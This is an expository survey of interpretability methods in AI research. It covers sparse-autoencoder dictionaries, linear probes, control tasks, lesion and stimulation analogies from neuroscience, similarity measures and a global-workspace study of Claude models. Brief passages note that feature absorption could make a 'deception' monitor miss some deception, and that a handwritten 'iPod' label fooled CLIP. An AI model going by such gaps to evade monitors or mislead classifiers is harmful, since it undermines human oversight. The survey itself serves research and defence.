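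### What dictionaries find in a language model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the best-known success. The researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million dictionary items on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held that item at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

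The researchers encode the activation with the autoencoder and record the part it fails to reconstruct. They then change one entry of the code, decode it, and add that part back, so the altered activation differs from the original only along one direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole, because a researcher chose the example from millions and the experiment did not compare the intervention with the obvious alternative of asking the model to talk about the bridge.

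Other studies of entire dictionaries have found several systematic problems. One is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature that responds to "bank" in a small autoencoder may split in a larger one into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement, or into low-level features that respond to the word "bank" in any context, which is less useful. The method does not determine which size gives the features that the network itself uses.

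In feature absorption, an item for a general property fails to respond in some cases where the property is present. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which an item for words starting with S does not respond to "short" because a separate item for "short" responds instead. The arithmetic resembles that of item D. Let "starts with S" point to (1, 0) and the rest of what the model represents about "short" point to (0, 1), so that the activation for the word is (1, 1). A faithful code activates both items, with strengths that sum to 2. If the item for "short" instead points to (0.71, 0.71), that item alone rebuilds the activation at a strength of 1.41. Both the sum and the number of active items are lower, so JumpReLU and TopK do not remove the incentive for absorption.

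To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues compared a dictionary item with a probe trained on the same property. If the probe responds strongly to a word, the item does not, and another active item points partly in the probe's direction, that other item has probably absorbed the first. The check works only for properties that researchers already know how to label. Absorption matters for safety because a monitor built on a "deception" item could miss kinds of deception for which the dictionary has a more specific item.

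The dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs, and TopK designs were less stable than the standard one. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary most. Broader clusters of meaning are also more stable than single features. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the language model lacks it, since another seed might have found it.

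Some dictionary items never respond, and in a badly tuned autoencoder these can make up as much as half of the dictionary. These "dead" features waste capacity but don't mislead anyone. Instability is more serious, because two people with the same data can give different accounts of what a model represents, each with a low reconstruction error.

### The 2025 tests against simple baselines

Even if the true features are unknown, researchers can still test whether a dictionary helps with a task that has a known answer. Three groups did this in 2025, with mostly poor results.

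In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared a linear probe, which reads the whole activation, with probes that read only a few entries of an autoencoder's code. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit even the training examples. With about twenty items, the probe fitted them and handled similar prompts, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds, which a monitor would face in practice. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one on the originals, so part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. The team announced that it would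 lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 classification datasets under conditions in which interpretable features ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. Probes on the dictionary's code beat the baselines on some datasets, but with that many datasets, some wins will occur by luck. The team therefore compared a toolkit of standard methods with one that also included the autoencoder probes, choosing a method for each dataset without looking at the test results. The larger toolkit was not consistently better. The autoencoders also seemed useful for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the team then obtained similar results with simpler methods.

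AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested steering, which means pushing a model to write about a chosen concept. A language model judge rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. Simply telling the model to include the concept worked best, and the autoencoders did worse than several basic methods.

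Replies to these tests have mainly concerned how to choose features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad et al., 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the concept into the output, and reports that keeping only the second kind improved steering two- to threefold.

AxBench labelled dictionary items with descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for items that were active mainly in posts with a given tag. They kept the fifty best pairs of item and tag for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, steering in a Gemma model came close to LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model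 with little compute. Prompting still worked better. Steering worked nearly as well with items chosen only for matching a tag as with items that also had to pass a check on their causal effect, which suggests that the activity of a well-labelled item is a fair guide to its influence.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the autoencoders. The LoRA figure came from AxBench, which used its own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "*controlled* damage" and consider it useful mostly in research, as a way to check that a label is right.

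Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied differently in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. All three tests began with a concept that someone had already named and labelled, which gives supervised methods an obvious advantage. A dictionary may still be the better tool for finding concepts that no one has named yet. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes dictionaries harder to test, because no one can count the concepts they have missed.

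By late 2026 researchers had largely accepted this narrower role. Barez and colleagues recommend autoencoders for exploration and probes or other supervised methods when the target is known. They advise treating a dictionary as one workable decomposition among several, not as the list of true features. They report that better scores on accuracy and sparsity, which the loss rewards, do not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind still published a new collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models in 2025, after its own negative results. Anthropic moved on to transcoders, which rebuild a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. In the largest version, one set of dictionaries replaces every neuron layer of a model. In an 18-layer test model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

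Some researchers now change the model to suit the dictionary. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary's directions towards right angles, the low overlap that signal engineers had needed for recovery. Each activation then has a single sparse code. But the code describes the altered model, and anyone studying the original still can't tell whether an activation is A and B together or C reversed.

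## Probing, from linguistics and brain decoding

In probing, researchers start with a property they can already name, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and test whether a simple classifier can predict it from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead produces directions whose meanings researchers have to work out afterwards.

A probe is a function that takes an activation *h* and returns a label *y* from a fixed list. To make one, researchers run a trained network on many inputs and pair the *h* from each with its correct label. They fit the probe's weights to most of these pairs without changing the network's weights. The probe's score is the share of labels it gets right on the remaining pairs. That score means little without a baseline, such as the score for always guessing the most common label.

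A linear probe measures the activation along one direction and adds a constant. Suppose a probe fitted to detect whether a sentence's subject is plural has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the constant −2. The activation (2, 1, 2) measures 2.8 along that direction, and adding the constant gives 0.8. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.8), turns this into a probability of about 0.69, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. If there are more than two labels, each has its own direction and constant. Some researchers instead use a small neural network as the probe, which can find patterns that no single direction separates.

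### Questions from linguistics

Barez and colleagues trace probing to a series of language studies that began in 2015 and flourished between 2016 and 2019. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) took networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector and trained classifiers to predict from that vector the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. For one kind of network, trained to reproduce its input sentence, the classifiers predicted length with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common of the eight length ranges.

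Shi, Padhi and Knight had probed translation networks for grammar in 2016. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, credit both groups with the approach and extended it to ten tasks. The probe had to predict the tense of the main verb in one task, whether the subject was singular or plural in another, and the depth of the parse tree, a diagram of how a sentence's words group together, in a third. Each task had 100,000 training sentences. Because long sentences tend to have deep trees, the researchers chose sentences in which depth was not correlated with length. They also tested tense on verbs that did not appear in the training sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing particular words.

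*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looks for a sentence's whole parse tree in its word vectors. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link from "was". The probe is a matrix B, trained to make the squared distance between two transformed word vectors, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², match the number of links between the words.

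Squaring the distances lets a tree fit into a vector space. Suppose a word has three neighbours in the tree. Each neighbour must be at distance 1 from that word and distance 2 from the other neighbours. Ordinary distances cannot do this, because two points that are both 1 away from a centre are 2 apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. But if the central word is at the origin and its neighbours are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distances are 1 and 2. Any tree fits exactly in this way if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

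Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* also looks at subject-verb agreement. Even as he added plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the probe on BERT placed the subject and verb close together. The recovered trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

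This borrowing from linguistics is documented. Linguists supplied the labelled sentences and the formalism of syntax trees, but the trees had to be adapted. Two words in a linguist's tree are either linked or not, whereas a network's vectors are continuous and hold much besides grammar, so the probe recovers only approximate distances between words, in one part of the vector space. The two fields were already close, though, because most people who studied language networks were language researchers. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the mechanistic community later took up linear probes and inherited the criticisms that language researchers had already made of them.

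### Brain decoding as a parallel

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain scans years before this. Functional MRI divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and estimates the activity in each. Haxby and colleagues (2001) scanned people who were looking at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. Each category produced its own pattern across part of the visual system, and the researchers could still identify the category after excluding the regions that responded to it most strongly. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, then trained a neural network to classify the patterns, and it reached 83% accuracy on data outside its training set.

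Kamitani and Tong's 2005 result was more surprising because the signal they decoded seemed too fine for the scanner. Cells in the primary visual cortex prefer particular orientations, but a voxel there contains something like 40,000 neurons, so one would expect their preferences to cancel out. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* recounts that some voxels were still slightly biased towards one orientation, and that a linear classifier could combine these biases. Suppose each voxel's response differs by 0.2 between two orientations, with noise of size 1. A guess from one voxel is right 54% of the time. If the noise is independent across voxels, averaging 400 of them reduces it to 0.05, and the guess is right 98% of the time.

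Brain decoding came before probing and uses almost the same procedure, but that does not show that probing was borrowed from it. The histories by Barez and colleagues and by Saphra and Wiegreffe both trace probing through language research. Training a classifier on recorded data is also a general-purpose method that either field could have arrived at independently, so brain decoding is best counted as a parallel.

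In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell did apply the neuroscientists' method to an artificial network, to check the neuroscience. They trained the network on six categories of photographs from an earlier scanning study and ran pattern analyses on its activations. The results agreed with two scanning studies that contradicted each other, one of them Haxby's. If one system can produce the evidence for both accounts, decoding its patterns does not settle which account is right.

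### Present is not the same as used

The 400-voxel classifier combines all the voxels using weights fitted to its task, but no part of the brain need combine them that way. Similarly, a probe can extract a property from a network even if no later part of the network uses it.

Adi and colleagues found a clear case when they tested sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, alongside those from trained networks. Averaging discards word order and seems to discard sentence length as well. Nobody had designed or trained the averages to record length, but probes still recovered it 45% to 65% of the time. This was possible because word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged, so longer sentences give shorter average vectors. If the word vectors were random, the average of 20 would be about half as long as the average of 5.

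Conneau and colleagues found something similar when they probed a network with random weights. The probe scored 89.2% on tense, against 89.5% to 90.5% for the same design after training on translation, so training had added almost nothing that the probe could detect. The word vectors that went into the network already carried tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a rough average of the vectors was enough. Training helped more with tree depth, where accuracy rose from 46% to about 52%.

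Hewitt concedes in his blog post that probing addresses only a "proxy question". A probe shows whether a network encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract, which is weaker than showing that the network has learned the property. Adi and colleagues had started by reasoning in the other direction, that if no classifier can predict a property, the vector does not encode it in a useful way. That conclusion also depends on the classifier, since a stronger one might succeed.

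### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "bank" might have tag 17 in every context. A probe can score well on these labels only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

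Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones, and a small probe scores 95% and 58%. Their selectivities are 27 and 37 points. The large probe beats the small one by two points on the real tags but by twelve on the random ones, which can only be memorised. Its extra accuracy may therefore come from its capacity, and the small probe's score is the better guide to the activation. Selectivity alone is not enough to choose a probe, because a poor probe scoring 60% and 10% would have a selectivity of 50 points. Hewitt and Liang look for both high accuracy and high selectivity.

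On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Dropout, a common safeguard that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Probes tagged slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but were about five points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there to memorise.

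*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind the control. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective one tested, but other experiments in the study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The control can mislead because an activation that preserves which word it came from contains enough information to look up that word's tag, even if the tag was chosen at random. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activation as well as the probe.

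### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps by predicting the labels. If it gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at *p* = 0.9. Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

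One way to measure this is to count the bits needed to send the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The other is to send the labels in blocks and let Bob train his own copy of the probe as they arrive. For example, 1,000 labels with four possible tags take 2,000 bits without any learning. Alice sends the first 100 in 200 bits. A probe trained on those gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5 for the next 400, which take 400 bits. Retrained on all 500, it gives 0.9 for the rest, which take about 76. The total is 676 bits. On random tags, the probabilities might be 0.3 and then 0.7, and the total is about 1,150 bits. Both probes rank the correct tag first every time in the last block, so their accuracy is identical, but the random tags took much more data to learn.

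Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are in kilobits and include the bits needed to encode the weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
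| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, where the representations contain no context, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word while a real one can depend on the sentence. The real tags still have a shorter code length. At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy did not, so it needs much less hand-tuning than selectivity did.

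### The objection from information theory

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues objected to the idea that a probe measures how much a network knows about language. A network computes its activations from the text, and by a basic theorem, processing data cannot add information about anything else. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the text, R the activation and Y the label, then I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Suppose a reader has 4 bits of uncertainty about a word's tag before reading the sentence and 0.1 bits after. The sentence carries 3.9 bits about the tag, and no layer can carry more. A layer that preserves enough to reconstruct the sentence carries exactly 3.9 bits, even if its weights are random.

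The same view weakens the case for small probes. If the tags have 4 bits of entropy and a probe predicts them with an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activation must carry at least 3.7 bits of information about them. A better probe with a loss of 0.15 bits raises that minimum to 3.85. The best probe available, however large, therefore gives the closest estimate of the information.

The theorem is right, but few people who use probes care about the quantity it concerns. An encrypted copy of a book holds the same information as the book, but no one can read it without the key. Voita and Titov accept the bound, since mutual information limits how far any probe can compress the labels, but their code length also counts the complexity of the probe. Two activations with equal information can therefore have different code lengths if one needs a more complicated probe. Ease of extraction also affects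 what the network can use, because its neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums of the activation, much as a linear probe does. A property that only a large probe can decode would probably also be hard for the next layer to extract. After these replies, probing supports a narrower claim about what a specified kind of probe can easily learn to decode from a specified amount of data.

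### Removing the property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a network uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the network's activations. Researchers train a linear probe for the property and delete the probe's direction from every activation. They repeat this on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered activations and see whether its predictions get worse. For comparison, they test the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

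The repetition is necessary because a network may store a property more than once. Suppose the first two positions of an activation are both +1 for a plural subject and both −1 for a singular one. A probe may rely on the first position alone. Deleting that position reduces the probe to chance accuracy, but a new probe can read the second position without error, and so can the rest of the network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the network needs a property. Its experiments use small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. Probes scored 100% on the brackets, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within a tenth of a point of the 24% baseline. Selectivity was close to its maximum, but that doesn't show whether deleting the probe's direction would remove the property.

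Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property does not predict how much removing that property harms the network. Their test can remove too little or too much. Deleting every linear trace of a property can leave a nonlinear one, like the "exactly one of the two" pattern that no straight line separates. If features share dimensions, like the three arrows at 120 degrees, deleting A's direction also cuts the reading for B from 1 to 0.75, so the damage to B may be what worsens the predictions. Deleting random directions for comparison is only a partial safeguard, because features related to A probably overlap with it more than a random direction does. Causal methods that swap a property's value instead of erasing it avoid some of these problems.

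### Probes as detectors

Many of these difficulties matter less to someone who only needs a detector. A probe that reliably flags harmful prompts, as the linear probe in Google DeepMind's 2025 comparison did, is useful whether or not the model uses the property the probe detects. The main risk is that the cues the probe learned to rely on may be missing when the data change.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to test for one such shortcut. When researchers copy activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run, only some of the copied states recover the answer. They use a probe to distinguish the states that succeed from those that fail. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along a state was.

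The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives 0.5. Suppose half the states are early, and 80% of early states succeed but only 20% of late ones do. A probe that only distinguishes early from late states would have an AUROC of 0.8. On a task where position makes no difference to success, its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

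To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position and removes everything else. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position. But each probe covered a single task and layer, so the controls do not show how well it would work on another task.

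A shortcut that nobody controlled for can go unnoticed as long as the test data resemble the training data. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, a probe that reported the most common tense in each sentence, rather than the tense of the main verb, would score about 95%. It would be wrong whenever the two differ, so if they differed in half the sentences of a new collection of text, its accuracy would drop to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

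## Recording, lesion and stimulation experiments from brain research

Recordings alone cannot show whether a brain uses a signal, so neuroscientists also damage cells and stimulate them. Researchers can do all three kinds of experiment on neural networks, where the same input gives the same activations on every run. One run is therefore enough where a physiologist has to average dozens of trials. A researcher can also disable a component for one run and restore it exactly for the next.

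### The strongest stimulus

Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while they shone spots and bars of light into the animals' eyes. Flooding the eye with light had little effect, but a narrow bar at the right place and angle made a cell fire vigorously, and turning the bar by 90 degrees usually silenced it.

Researchers have two ways to look for the inputs that most activate a neuron in an artificial network. They run many texts or images through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest activation, or they start from random input and adjust it repeatedly to raise the neuron's output. They can test millions of inputs, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could test only what they thought of while the electrode stayed in place.

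The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual sample of what it responds to. If a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens and someone reads the top 20, they have seen 0.2% of those tokens. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in the language model BERT whose top-activating sentences shared an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. Reading examples from every level of activation guards against this.

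Some brain cells appear to stand for a single concept. The "Jennifer Aniston" cell came from a study of people with epilepsy, in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Another cell in that study responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues (2021) found similar neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, and cited the human cells as a precedent. One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the word "spider". If words and pictures drive the same neurons, a written label might override a picture. Sticking a note that read "iPod" on an apple did make the model classify it as an iPod.

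A cell that responds to only one of 100 pictures may also respond to many things that weren't shown. Waydo, Quiroga and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a given stimulus activates about 0.5% of the cells in the human medial temporal lobe. If a person recognises 20,000 things, each cell responds to about 100 of them, but a session with 100 pictures will include an average of only 0.5 of those. Most cells would not respond during the session, and most of those that did would respond to a single picture and so appear specific to it. In an artificial network, researchers can also test the other 19,900 pictures.

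### Lesions

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with a neutral value and see what changes. Zero may not be neutral, though it is the obvious choice. If a neuron's output is always between 4.9 and 5.1, later layers have adapted to values near 5, and setting the output to zero disrupts them far more than the neuron's normal variation does. Replacing the output with its average removes only what the neuron conveys about the particular input.

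Neurologists put most trust in a double dissociation. In the textbook case, damage to one brain area harms speech but spares comprehension, and damage to another area does the reverse. Either half alone would be weak evidence that speech and comprehension depend on different areas, because any general loss of capacity shows up first on the harder task. Difficulty cannot explain both halves, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

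Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. Plaut (1995) damaged different parts of a small artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some lesions mainly impaired its reading of concrete words and others its reading of abstract words, although no part of the network was dedicated to either. Conversely, an ablation that changes little may still have removed something that mattered. When Wang and colleagues (2022) ablated the attention heads that gave a small language model its answer to a simple grammatical puzzle, other heads took over their role within the same run.

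### Stimulation

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. While the monkeys watched, the researchers passed a current through a cluster of cells that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. This showed that the cells contributed to the decision, which recordings could not have shown.

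Steering, the network version of stimulation, adds a direction to a model's activations. A common way to find that direction is to subtract one average activation from another. If activations average (3, 1, 2) on cheerful texts and (1, 1, 0) on gloomy ones, the difference is (2, 0, 2), and adding half of it moves any activation by (1, 0, 1). The direction also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts, so if the cheerful texts were shorter, steering with (2, 0, 2) may make the model's output briefer as well as more cheerful.

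An electrode's current excites whichever cells are nearby. Steering a language model has a similar problem when features overlap, because adding one feature's direction also changes the readings for the others. Very strong steering pushes activations outside their range in training, and the model's text becomes incoherent. Researchers therefore try several strengths and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

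### Comparing whole patterns

A single cell in a monkey has no obvious counterpart in a network, nor does a neuron in one network have one in another. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) addressed this with representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by how each one's responses to a set of stimuli relate to each other. For each system, the researcher computes how different the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, usually as one minus their correlation. The researcher then correlates the two systems' lists of differences, often by rank, to get the final score.

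Suppose a brain region's responses to cat and dog differ by 0.2, to dog and car by 0.8, and to cat and car by 0.9, while a network's responses to the same pairs differ by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though nobody has matched any brain cell with a network neuron.

The score can be high even when two systems respond to different things. Suppose one system responds only to the object in a picture and the other only to the background. If the pictures show two animals on grass and two cars on roads, both systems treat the animal pictures as alike, the car pictures as alike and every mixed pair as different, so their correlation is 1. If the pictures instead show a cat on grass, a cat on a road, a car on grass and a car on a road, the first system treats the two cats as alike, the second treats the two grass pictures as alike, and the correlation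 across the six pairs drops to −0.5. A high score may therefore reflect the choice of pictures unless the experimenter separates the properties in this way.

Kornblith and colleagues (2019) cited this method when they proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing layers and networks. They subtract each neuron's average across inputs, then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for one network and L for the other.

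CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. Neuroscience contributed the idea of comparing tables of similarity, but the formula comes from kernel methods in machine learning.

CKA gives great weight to inputs that produce extreme activations. When each network has one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. If one neuron outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0 on five inputs and the other outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0, CKA is 0. If both output 10 on the last input instead, CKA rises to 0.91, although the neurons are still uncorrelated on the other four. Nguyen and colleagues later traced blocks of seemingly identical layers in image networks to a handful of inputs with very large activations.

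### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether experiments like these would explain a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

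They also knew what description of a processor a good method should lead towards. A processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion study that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves about 385 whose removal stopped only one or two. By the usual reasoning of a lesion study, those that stopped only Donkey Kong would be considered specific to that game.

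Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and removing it breaks any game that needs that operation when it starts. The result depends on which games the experimenters chose, and they expected it not to carry over to others.

The other methods did no better. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types, although the chip has only one physical type. The switching of some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual cell's firing tracks a stimulus, but those transistors did not deal with brightness directly. The data were complete and noise-free, so more data would not have helped.

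Jonas and Kording remark that lesions might have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game, which uses nearly everything at once. Network researchers have a good reply to this problem because they can write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, so that only one computation in the language model changes.

Interpretability researchers can also exchange a value instead of destroying it. A machine can break for countless reasons, so seeing it break when a part is missing tells researchers little about what that part did. A specific new answer is much less likely to appear by accident. On the chip, the equivalent experiment would be to run a program that adds 2 and 3, overwrite the 3 in its register with a 4, and check that the result is 6. The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" also exchanged a value. Activation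 patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, makes such exchanges routine.

Jonas and Kording also recommend trying methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on brains, and network researchers have begun testing their own methods this way. Examples include the 2022 toy models and Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues built in 2023 to turn a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

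This reply defends only studies that go on to propose what each part does. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many stop at finding the parts. They cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating the layers that carry a fact in a GPT model did not show where to intervene to change that fact. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they made progress on what each one does only after they had proposed a sequence of computational steps to look for.

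### A borrowed view of the brain

Interpretability researchers have also looked to neuroscience for general views of what an explanation should be. Barack and Krakauer (2021) distinguish two. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by particular neurons and their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by how the activity of a whole population of neurons moves through a space of possible patterns.

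In 2023 Zou and colleagues used this distinction to introduce representation engineering, associating circuits research with the Sherringtonian view and their own approach with the Hopfieldian one. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest, recorded the activations, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of difference. They then used that direction to detect the property in question, or added it to the activations to steer the model.

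Principal component analysis and steering would work the same way without either of the views Barack and Krakauer describe, so those views are framing rather than a borrowed method. The framing still supported treating directions as the proper level of explanation for large models, where tracing individual circuits may not be feasible. Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers usually choose a level because earlier studies used it, so giving a reason is an improvement.

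### A global workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory gave interpretability researchers a more definite idea. Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache later proposed that neurons with long-range connections broadcast the workspace's contents to the processors. Their version predicts that the workspace holds very little at once and that information enters it abruptly. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either flares up across the brain, which they call "ignition", or dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold can lead to either outcome.

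In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They studied only function and took no position on whether a model has experiences.

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, came from interpretability. For each layer, it assigns a direction to every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. To find the direction for "spider", the researchers measured how much a tiny push on the activation at one token would raise the model's score for "spider" at that token or any later one, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what it is about to say in one context.

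They then used a relative of matching pursuit to find the part of each activation that a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, can rebuild. They call the set of points that can be built this way the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space behaves like a workspace, they mainly swapped one word's direction for another's. The results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless the table lists another model.

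| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents can be reported | The model silently picks a sport, and the researchers swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | It names rugby. Across 14 categories, the new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| It responds to instructions | The model works out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in successive layers |
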